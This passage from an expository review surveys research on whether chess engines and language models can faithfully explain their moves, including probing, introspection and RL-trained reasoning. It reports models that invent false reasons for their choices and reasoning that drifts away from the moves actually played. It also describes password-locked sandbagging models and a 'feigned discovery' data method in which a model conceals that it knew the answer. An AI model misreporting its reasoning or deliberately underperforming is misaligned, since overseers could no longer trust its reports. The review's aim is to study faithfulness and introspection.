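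These results count against the idea that the network routinely calculates a mate and then plays the first move. They are less damaging to the original paper's claim. One of its authors replied under the post that the compositions may be so hard that the network often gets the first move right by luck. The original team had used the tiny network to remove puzzles where a natural-looking first move happened to be correct, and p.b. had not. The same author thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. p.b. accepted that the data would fit a mixture of calculation and pattern recognition in which pattern recognition accounts for most of the network's success, though the post still rules out calculation as a substantial part of it.

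The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, and part of the disagreement is about words. The 2024 paper claims *look-ahead* along one line and says it did not test for *search*, which means comparing several lines. Cruz looked for search in 609 puzzles with an alternative line. When he corrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. A search would produce this switch, but so could two memorised patterns competing for the move. A decisive test might need control over the training games, so that researchers could see how the network handles a combination it has not seen in training.

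The evidence can support a stated reason without settling the dispute. Suppose somebody attached a text module to Leela and it printed, "The knight goes to g6 because the rook will give mate on h4." The patching results support that sentence whether the network calculated the mate or recognised it, since the rook's future square helped to produce the move either way. "I calculated the mate and checked Black's replies" would be a much stronger claim, and nobody has shown that it would be true.

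### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

A network may represent the right continuation and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies puzzles where this happens in the same Leela network. It uses the *logit lens*, which sends the activations from an intermediate layer straight to the part of the network that picks the move. This gives the move the network would have played if its later layers had contributed nothing.

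In a tournament between these cut-off versions, playing strength rose from 351 Elo for the bare input to 1670 for the version just before the full network, which reached 2268. But often a middle layer ranked the correct move first and the final output was a different move. The researchers call puzzles where this happened "forgotten puzzles". After applying filters like those of the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

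Because each of the 15 layers produces a move, some will be correct by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the patching, the attention test and the probe on the forgotten puzzles. The results looked similar to those on the solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The later moves of the winning line were still represented and still raised the probability of the correct first move, but not by enough. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so it was overturned in the final part of the last layer.

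The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet when the researchers gave it the positions after both moves, its estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move 97% of the time. They found that the late layers increasingly favour safe features of a position over aggressive ones. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference causes many of the failures, but the figure doesn't measure how many other positions the network would play worse after the same change.

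An explanation based only on the middle layers would therefore get these moves wrong, and might describe a fine sacrifice that the network never played. A faithful account would have to mention the late shift towards safety, which a chess commentator would be unlikely to give as a reason.

The forgotten puzzles also complicate any claim that Leela's network plays the best move it can. The altered runs show that it can produce a better move than the one it plays, and nobody has told it to play badly. The researchers also checked the network's training target, which comes from the engine's full search, and found that it would put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the network is failing at its own training task.

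### Teaching grandmasters concepts that have no name

All these studies look for something people can already describe, such as a threat or a future move. AlphaZero may also choose moves for reasons that chess players have no word for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such reasons and teach them to people.

They began with AlphaZero's search, which records the line it rates highest and others it rates lower. The researchers ran the network on every position along the top-rated line and along several of the lower-rated ones. They then looked for a set of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that scored the top-rated line above the others at each step. This set, called a *concept vector*, works like the weights of a linear probe, except that no human supplied the concept. It is supposed to measure whatever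 the top-rated line has more of. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the comparison.

A single position yields few comparisons for fitting so many weights. A vector may fit that position but mean nothing elsewhere, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on positions showing the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. If the concept was useful, this training should improve its moves on the remaining positions more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games would. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the rest, discarding vectors that could be reconstructed as accurately from the network's activations on human games as from its activations on AlphaZero's games.

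Strengthening a vector of this kind in the activations of AlphaZero's network made the network better at puzzles on the matching theme, so such vectors can influence its moves. The test used strategic themes that chess players already have names for, so the evidence that the new concepts influence moves is indirect.

Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table converts the paper's percentages back into numbers of puzzles. The paper does not identify which results belong to which grandmaster.

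| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +1 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but these numbers are very small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who looked at AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, although the test with the earlier version of AlphaZero included a similar comparison. We therefore can't tell whether the players learned the particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

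One concept shows how hard it is to put such a reason into words. In an opening position, the grandmaster made the natural move 9.Be3. AlphaZero preferred to play 9.Bg5 first, to provoke 9...h6, and then retreat the bishop to e3. The resulting position is the same except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. This matters in one later line, where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is weak, but it loses if the pawn is on h7.

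"It provokes h6" explains this one move well, and the grandmaster understood it at once. But the same concept vector covers a position where White gains space on both sides of the board by advancing a pawn in front of the king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving your own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with tactics against weaknesses. That description would fit a large share of good chess. The grandmaster seems to have learned more from the examples than the description conveys, since he found none of AlphaZero's four plans for the concept before the training and two out of four afterwards.

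Another grandmaster was tested on a different concept, playing for space while behind in material. The player found AlphaZero's pawn advance in an early puzzle but rejected a similar advance in the final test because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. The researchers concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept.

The study gives some evidence that examples can teach people part of what guides AlphaZero's choices before anyone has a name for it. After studying them, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often, but the study doesn't show that they chose it for the same reason. A program describing such a concept would have to invent a term or use familiar ones like "space" and "activity". A reader would probably find the familiar words plausible, even if they left out most of what distinguished AlphaZero's move from the natural one.

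## Language models trained to move silently and then asked why

AlphaZero and Leela can't explain their moves because neither produces text. A language model can also learn to give a move without any written reasoning, but it can still answer questions afterwards. Emil Ryd's forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes such an experiment with chess puzzles and three simpler tasks.

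The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b using *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on example answers. Each chess example paired a Lichess puzzle in FEN with the first move of its solution and nothing else. The model had to find the move in a single *forward pass*, one run through the layers of its network.

The researchers tested the models on the 100 easiest puzzles to keep the training short. After a model replied with its move, they asked it to justify the move and describe what had changed on the board. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the rules and graded the reply. Because the model moved before it was questioned, this method avoids one problem that Herrewijnen and colleagues raise, that asking a model to explain itself can alter its decision.

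The judge still had no way of knowing what really produced a chess move, which is why the other three tasks are useful.

### Three tasks that are easier to check

In the easiest task, the models had to sort four to eight different whole numbers into increasing order. A model that couldn't explain its sorting would be unlikely to explain its chess moves.

The second task used two tables, one giving a number for each of several Greek letters and the other a color for each number. The model received two letters and had to reply with a color. If alpha is 9, gamma is 4 and the color for 5 is green, then the answer for alpha and gamma is green, because 9 − 4 = 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the model had to learn the rule from the training examples. It couldn't memorize the answers, because every example came with new random tables.

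A model that reliably gets this right has almost certainly looked up the 9 and the 4 and worked out the 5. The researchers could therefore compare the explanation with a known intermediate step. If the model says it added the numbers, it is wrong. Chess has no such known step, because two players can find the same move in different ways.

The third task was Hot Square Capture, a game the researchers invented. Each side has one piece on a four-by-four board. The pieces start at a1 and d4 and move one square up, down or sideways. A piece can capture only if it starts from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern that includes a1 and d4. When the two pieces are on squares that share an edge, exactly one of them is on a hot square. Both models had presumably read a lot about chess, but neither could have seen commentary on this game.

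### Better moves and invented reasons

Accuracy rose on every task during training, but the grades for explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture moves didn't. For these two games, the models usually made up reasons that contradicted the rules. One explanation of a Hot Square Capture move listed "the square between the two pieces is a hot square" among the conditions for a valid move, but the game has no such rule.

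A wrong reason can be faithful, like the mistaken checkmate in the first section, but it is unlikely to produce mostly correct moves. A model may also have had no rule to report. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions (16 squares for one piece, 15 for the other and two sides to move), so a model could memorize many of the answers.

In chess, gpt-oss-20b's explanations became harder to read as training went on. Llama's explanations were partly readable but often wrong. They referred to pieces only by their squares, such as "the a1" or "c2", and the training answers also gave moves as squares.

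Sorting was the exception, but the models' explanations were unreliable there too. They sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically, like words. Even their better explanations are weak evidence, because the sorted list was already in the conversation and "increasing order" is the obvious guess. In a variant of the table task that used addition, the models named the correct rule fairly often after training, but they had guessed it about as often before any training.

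They also trained the models on Hot Square Capture with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good outcomes instead of supplying example answers. This time the models could write freely before giving a move, an approach the next section covers in chess. Both models learned to play well, but their written reasoning was incoherent or illegible. Before training, both had said they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama gave incorrect rules, and gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know the rules.

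This surprised the researchers, who had expected readable reasoning to develop. A commenter found it less surprising, because writing "I know the rules" would not have earned the model more reward.

### How much the chess failure proves

The most serious limitation is that the chess training damaged the models' ability to talk about chess. It ran for much longer than the training on the other tasks, and the models increasingly answered any chess question with a move. The researchers had mixed ordinary question-and-answer examples into the training to prevent this, but the examples helped only somewhat. Without them, the models completely lost the ability to explain moves.

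So the chess result doesn't show whether the model has no access to its reasons or has lost the ability to discuss the game. One test would be to ask the trained model simple questions unrelated to its choice, such as which piece stands on d5. If it failed those, its failure to justify a move would be weak evidence about its self-knowledge. Hot Square Capture and the table task provide better evidence, since the researchers report the general loss of coherence only for chess.

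The models also learned the tasks very narrowly. After learning to sort, they did notably worse when asked to insert a new number into a sorted list. Such a narrow skill may be harder, or even impossible, to put into words. The researchers add that their tasks are very simple, so it is hard to extrapolate from them to the reports they care about most, such as a model describing its own misaligned goals. They also concede that what they call the correct reasoning is an assumption about what happens inside the model, though they chose tasks where they thought it was unlikely to be wrong.

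One commenter objected that the experiment covered two quite small models without reasoning training. After being told that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, the commenter withdrew the objection about reasoning and said the results were now more surprising. The objection about size still stands. Another commenter expected larger, newer models to do better, especially on tasks they hadn't been directly trained on.

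### Reporting a preference

Models have done better in experiments that ask them for something smaller than the reasoning behind a chess move. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional agents. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The researchers gave each agent five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and the agent picked the option with the higher score:

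score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each w is a weight and each a is an attribute's value on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the condos are equal on every other attribute. A condo with 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.9 for floor area scores 40 − 36 = 4. One with 0.4 and 0.2 scores 32 − 8 = 24, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceilings.

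The models were shown 50 of each agent's choices but never the weights. The researchers then had each model make new choices and used these to estimate the weights it was using. They asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute in separate conversations, so it couldn't work out the answer by looking back at its choices. It also couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because they were random.

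The correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For the original models, which had not learned the agents' preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The same kind of comparison revealed lucky guesses in the table task, but here the trained models pass it.

Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

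Plunkett and colleagues built on work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to be, for example, risk-seeking or risk-averse, and found that the models could then describe these tendencies. A comment under Ryd's post suggests that this may be easier than explaining a strange game, because a model that learns to choose risky lotteries can describe itself as a familiar type of person, but no familiar type fits a model that learns to subtract numbers attached to Greek letters.

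The model did not necessarily look inward in either experiment. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training that instilled the weights may also have instilled a tendency to report them. The reports would then be accurate, but they would come from a process separate from the one that made the choices. If a chess model's stated reasons came from a separate process like this, they could stop being accurate when the player changed.

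### When accurate reports appear

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the test with five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. All five learned to choose well. Before the training, every model but the smallest had reported its preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. The new random preferences removed that advantage, and only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to regain accuracy. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices.

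The recovery came late in a better-tuned run of the 32-billion-parameter model. In this table, the first correlation compares the model's choices with the preferences the researchers were trying to teach it, and the second compares its reports with its choices.

| Training step | Choices and intended preferences | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

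A researcher who had stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the model could make decisions but not report on them. Both models in the silent-move experiment have fewer than 32 billion parameters, so these results give some support to the objection about size. They don't show that longer training would have helped, since longer training on chess moves made the explanations worse.

The quality of the reports depended on which layers the researchers trained as well as on model size. The 14-billion-parameter model reported badly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers gave reports that were useless or worse. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference must be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce verbal answers to use it.

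To test whether reports and choices share a cause, the researchers made 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well. In each pair, only one model reported its preferences accurately. They then estimated how much each of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

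The similarity scores overlap too much to classify any individual model, and the preferences were simple weighted sums. But the result suggests that the silent-move training may have failed because it put the chess skill into layers that the models' explanations don't use. Nobody has tested this on the chess models.

### Reporting a state that somebody inserted

Researchers who insert a state into a network know what the model should report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He obtained a pattern for "all caps" by recording the activations produced by text in capital letters and subtracting those produced by a control text. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

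Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. They did so before the injection had affected any text they could have read back. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that much of the rest of what they say about the concept may be invented.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must run inside the network, not through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, beyond having a tendency to say a related word. Lindsey doesn't test this last condition directly.

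The third condition is a problem for any chess explanation given after the move, because the model can work out a sensible reason from its move and the position, just as an outsider can. So even a perfect explanation in Ryd's experiment would have been weak evidence of introspection. The weight reports don't have this weakness, because the model made its choices in other conversations.

Later studies found that noticing an injection is easier than identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and concludes that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that large open models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify it, and named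 common, concrete things such as an apple. A chess model could fail similarly by giving a familiar reason such as "it controls the center".

The information can also exist in a network without reaching the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It normally denied any injection, although its activations showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms.

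The largest negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. Yet in two of the models, a linear probe on the same activations detected the change with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%, so the information was present but missing from their answers. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, which shows that the test could detect this ability in a model that had it.

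Ferrara's models are small, and he leaves the question open for larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the wider evidence mixed. It cites one study in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

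### Training models to explain their own computation

If the information is present in the model but doesn't reach its answer, training might teach the model to report it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using labels from experiments on the model. In one task, they patched activations from one sentence into another and recorded whether the model's answer changed, and to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded what happened when they removed it. They then trained models to predict these outcomes in words.

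The table gives the percentage of explanations that exactly matched the outcome for Qwen3-8B, the model under study.

| Model giving the explanation | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training made the biggest difference, but Qwen was also better than Llama at explaining Qwen. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has special access to its own workings. In a third task, describing what particular activations in Llama 3.1 8B respond to, two close relatives of that model did about as well as the model itself on one of the main measures. The advantage may therefore come from having activations similar to those being explained.

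Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, while the training labels still describe the original. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that kept the model's behavior close to the original during this training. Some behavior shifted anyway, and the explanations mostly matched the new behavior. When the original and new behavior called for different explanations of a hint's effect, the model gave the one that fit its new behavior 79% of the time. Without the penalty, its explanations fit the original model better than the new one.

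*Introspection Adapters* (2026) studies broader habits. It trains many copies of a model, each with a known behavior, and then trains one small add-on meant to make any of the copies describe what it has learned. Some of the copies sandbag, answering math questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. An add-on that worked on models it wasn't trained on could help check a model's claim that it is trying its best, although a habit instilled for an experiment may be easier to report than one that developed by itself.

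In all these methods, a model has to report a limited fact, such as a weight, an inserted concept or the effect of a hint, and researchers can check the answer by experiment. In the silent-move experiment, models that had practiced only the moves had to report a whole chain of reasoning. The length of the chain can't be the only difference, because even a single subtraction was too much in the table task, and Qwen3-8B couldn't report five weights. But after training on the results of experiments, the same model predicted the effect of a hint well.

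Ryd's post proposes training the chess models to explain their moves, with a language model checking that each explanation correctly describes the board and the move's effects. This would probably remove many of the invented reasons, but it would also reward true remarks that don't explain the choice, such as the alphabetical program's remark about the rook in the first section. The researchers recognize that a sensible explanation may not be the real reason for a move, and suggest testing the trained models on other introspection tasks.

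Li and colleagues' approach would suit chess better. A researcher could run the first section's test, moving the black rook to see whether the model still plays Ne7+, and then train the model to predict the result. Training would then reward a plausible reason only if it matched what the model did. The model might learn to say which pieces its choice depended on, though still not how it got from those pieces to the move.

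## Language models trained to reason in words before they move

The models in Ryd's chess experiment moved first and explained afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the move. A chain of thought can influence the move because it comes first, and a language model takes in everything it has already written before it produces the next fragment of text. If it writes "a knight on e7 would attack the king and the rook" and then gives a move, those words are part of its input when it produces the move. But the network may arrive at the move without using them.

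In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a small language model on different kinds of chess data, then rewarded it for good moves. Two of the training recipes produced players of similar strength, but with one of them, the model's reasoning stopped matching its moves.

### Teaching a move or teaching a line

The model was Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. At first it played chess very badly. When the researchers asked it for the best move without listing the legal ones, only 8% of its answers were legal. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that earn a reward, so it works only if the model already gets some answers right. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning.

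The two most effective datasets contain no reasoning. The model receives a board diagram made of text characters and has to answer immediately. Each move is written as a starting square followed by a destination, so Ne7+ with a knight from d5 becomes `d5e7`.

The *Best Move* dataset asks only for the best move. One sample answer is:

`f4g2`

The *Best Line* dataset asks for the next four to six half-moves, with best play by both sides, and then the change in the engine's evaluation in centipawns. One sample answer is:

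`e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4 [Δ-21]`

For the knight position in the first section, the Best Move answer would be `d5e7`. A Best Line answer could be `d5e7 g8f8 e7c8 f8e8` and a number. In that line, the knight takes the rook on the third half-move. To get the line right, the model has to keep track of the pieces as they move.

For the larger runs, the researchers mixed each dataset with other material, including chess reasoning written by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That material taught Qwen to write out its reasoning before giving a move. The researchers kept Maverick's reasoning whenever its final answer was good enough, so some of it contains false statements about the board.

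Reinforcement learning then used four tasks: giving the best move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. In the first task, an engine ranked all the legal moves from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the model's reward depended on the rank of its move. The researchers did not reward the model's reasoning for being true or for leading to the move.

### Stronger play with weaker reasoning

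The table shows three large runs before and after reinforcement learning. The model in the third run trained on the Best Move mix and then on the Best Line mix, so it had twice as much fine-tuning as the others. "Trivial moves" are pawn moves at the edge of the board and aimless shuffles of the king or rook, which models sometimes play because they are safe.

| Measure | Best Move mix | Best Line mix | Best Move, then Best Line |
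|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% | 54% → 98% |
| Average rank of legal moves | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Trivial moves | 3% → 12% | 3% → 25% | 2% → 22% |
| Moves named in the reasoning that are legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% | 47% → 90% |
| Reasoning quality, from 1 to 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The first two models ended up about equally good at picking the best or worst of five moves, scoring between 57% and 62%. The Best Move model chose somewhat better moves of its own and played fewer trivial ones. Both had a higher average rank than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.66. But the researchers say that even their best model did poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3.

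For the last row of the table, gpt-oss-120b graded the reasoning in 400 replies on how effective it was, how efficient it was and how well the final answer matched it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call the third score "faithfulness", and the row averages all three. They show the faithfulness scores in a chart and report that the Best Move model became unfaithful during reinforcement learning, while the models trained on lines largely did not. The Best Move model's average of 2.2 supports this, because its faithfulness score must be below 5 even if it received the minimum of 1 on both other scores.

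One reply from the Best Move model received the lowest possible score for faithfulness. Its first block of reasoning includes the option of moving the king to f2, a note that king moves need care, and a suggestion to activate the rooks. The second block is empty. The model then outputs `b2b3`, a move that appears nowhere in the reasoning.

The Best Move model's reasoning became more accurate even as it became less connected to the moves the model played. The researchers had Llama 4 Maverick list every move and piece location mentioned in each reply, then checked the lists with a chess program. The share of mentioned moves that were legal rose from 48% to 83%, although the model wasn't rewarded for getting them right. This share doesn't measure how many moves a reply mentions, so a reply whose only move is a legal king move can score 100%.

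### How far to trust the judge

The researchers checked the judge by grading a sample of replies themselves, without knowing which model had written them. The judge's faithfulness scores correlated at 0.68 with the grades of one researcher, who read 96 replies, and at 0.43 with those of another, who read 73. For the other two qualities, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. The judge was therefore most reliable on faithfulness, the quality that matters here, but its scores were still rough. They are better evidence of a large difference between models than of the quality of a single reply.

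The researchers also told the judge to ignore whether the reasoning was true. Untrained Qwen's reasoning was well organized and got an average quality score of 6.3, higher than any trained version's, although only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal. The researchers recommend reading the quality scores alongside the accuracy figures.

The datasets' effects on reasoning quality differ clearly only in the large runs. With 15 million training tokens (fragments of text) instead of 60 million, reasoning quality fell from 4.6 to 2.1 for Best Move alone, from 4.2 to 2.4 for Best Line alone, and from 4.7 to 3.1 for the small Best Line mix. These averages include efficiency and effectiveness, so the match between text and move may have declined less than they suggest. But they don't support a simple rule that training on lines keeps the reasoning faithful.

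An earlier version of *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* also credited a second dataset, Guided Synthetic, with preserving faithful reasoning. In that dataset, a language model receives a line of play and explains in prose how good the line's first move is. The conference version credits only Best Line, and in its figures for Guided Synthetic, reasoning quality drops from 4.3 to 2.4.

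### Why a reward for the move can detach the text

The reinforcement learning method compares several replies to the same prompt. Here the model wrote eight replies each time, and each reply received a score of

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Here is how that could go in the knight position, with three replies instead of eight and invented rewards:

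| Reasoning | Move | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knight can attack the king and the rook. | Ne7+ | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| The king should head for the center. | Ne7+ | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| The knight can attack the king and the rook. | h3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The advantage applies to the whole reply, so training reinforces the irrelevant remark about the king as much as the first remark about the fork. In the third reply, training discourages a correct remark because a bad move followed it.

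Over thousands of positions, many of these accidents cancel out. If writing about the fork makes the model more likely to find Ne7+, such remarks will appear more often in well-rewarded replies, and training will strengthen them. But if the model finds Ne7+ equally often whatever it writes, the reward doesn't reinforce remarks about the fork, and the text can drift. Many training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, which would slow the drift, but the researchers had switched it off.

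That applies to every model in the study, so it doesn't explain why the two large runs differed. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the difference. Best Move data teaches a model to go straight from the board to a move, which may leave it good at choosing moves without written reasoning but weak at reasoning in words. It may then be justifying a move it has "already decided". Best Line data also teaches what the board looks like after each move and how good the result is, so the model may be better at working through a position in writing.

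Some evidence from another project fits this account. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six language models a position and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0.0%, including the version of Qwen that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained. The test is strict, since one misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong. But a model that loses track of the board after a few moves can't gain much by writing out a variation. Its best way to earn rewards may be to improve its immediate guess.

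The hidden skill can't be the whole explanation, though. A Best Line answer also begins with the best move, given without any reasoning, so this dataset trains the same direct skill. In the run that used both datasets, the model had all of the Best Move training and then the Best Line training, and its reasoning quality stayed close to 5. So a strong direct skill doesn't necessarily make the written reasoning disagree with the move. If the researchers are right, the important part of Best Line is what follows the first move.

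Another of their datasets shows that faithful training examples are not enough. A program based on Stockfish searched several moves, then described in words the lines it examined, the scores it found and the move it chose, so the texts accurately reported how it reached its choice. Yet after the model was trained on them and then on rewards, its reasoning quality fell from 4.4 to 2.3, and its moves were worse than those of most other runs. In a separate test, a smaller model learned to predict 71% of the tokens in these texts with near certainty, compared with 24% for Best Line. Most of those predictable tokens were in stock phrases between the moves. The model seems to have learned the wording of a search more easily than how to search.

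The study also found that models with better-rated reasoning before reinforcement learning tended to play better after it. Good reasoning might help a model find good moves, but the models with the highest ratings had also seen four to eight times as much training data as the rest, which could explain both their higher ratings and their better play.

### When the text and the move agree

The lay summary of *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* on the conference website describes faithful reasoning as "true to the final answer". The first section used a stricter standard, that a faithful explanation reports what led the system to its choice, so *consistency* is a better word for what the judge measured.

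A stated reason must be consistent with the move to be faithful. If the text argues for a king move and the model plays `b2b3`, the text has left out whatever led the model to choose that move. The text may still have affected the choice in a way readers can't see. The researchers note that useful reasoning doesn't have to be readable, as long as the steps help the model. So a low score shows that the text doesn't explain the move, but not that the model would have played the same move without it.

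A high consistency score is weaker evidence. The alphabetical program's unfaithful remark about the rook, in the first section, would earn full marks for consistency if the program printed it before playing Ne7+. A language model could do something similar if its network already favored Ne7+ before it wrote anything and the text merely led up to that move. The Best Line model's score of 5.1 doesn't rule out that its reasoning is like this.

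A direct test would keep the position fixed and change the reasoning. The researchers could cut the model's text short, delete it or replace it with reasoning that favors another reasonable move, and then ask for a move. If the Best Line model usually followed the new text and the Best Move model usually ignored it, that would be good evidence that the Best Line model uses what it writes. If both ignored it, the difference between them would be mostly one of presentation. The paper reports no experiment of this kind. (Tests that hide the move from a reader or slip a hint into the prompt approach the problem from other directions.)

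Even this test would have a weakness, because a model might follow an inserted text that tells it what to play but rely on its direct skill when it writes its own. A safer test would make smaller changes, such as altering one claim about an attacked piece, and check whether the model changes its move when that claim should matter.

The study also covers only one base model. A larger model might start out better at reasoning in words, which on the researchers' account should make the text more useful to it. It might also be better at choosing moves directly, and so need the text less.

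### Better reasoning on paper

Hwang and colleagues had trained language models on chess in a similar way a year earlier. They used 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles and gave the models a list of legal moves. In one version, a model earned a reward only for the correct move. In the other, the reward depended on a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the model's move, so a decent second-best move earned something too. The models also earned small rewards for putting their reasoning in the right place and writing it in English.

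The graded reward usually worked better, but every model leveled off at about 25–30% of puzzles solved, while a chess model rated 1800 solves 66.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before repeating the reinforcement learning. Both models wrote much fuller analyses, but Qwen solved about as many puzzles as before and Llama solved fewer.

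Neither the rewards nor the puzzle scores in this study compare the written reasoning with the move. The researchers read examples of the reasoning and describe it as structured but lacking in strategic coherence. They also take it as a sign of reasoning's value that models trained with the graded reward beat models trained to give only a move. But the first group also learned from rewards, while the second learned from correct answers. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same rewards without reasoning.

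### Master distillation and the pretense of discovery

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, thought the problem was a lack of good examples. Their method, *master distillation*, produces training texts by combining chess engines, which can find the right move but can't explain it, with language models, which can write explanations but often can't find the right move.

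First, Stockfish solves a puzzle and supplies its principal variation. A large language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then receives this solution and hints such as the puzzle's theme and difficulty. It must write four to ten sentences of analysis as if it did not know the answer and arrive at Stockfish's move, without mentioning the engine or revealing that it had the solution. The researchers call this "feigned discovery". They want the student model to learn how to find a move, and they worry that openly justifying a known answer would teach it only how to defend one.

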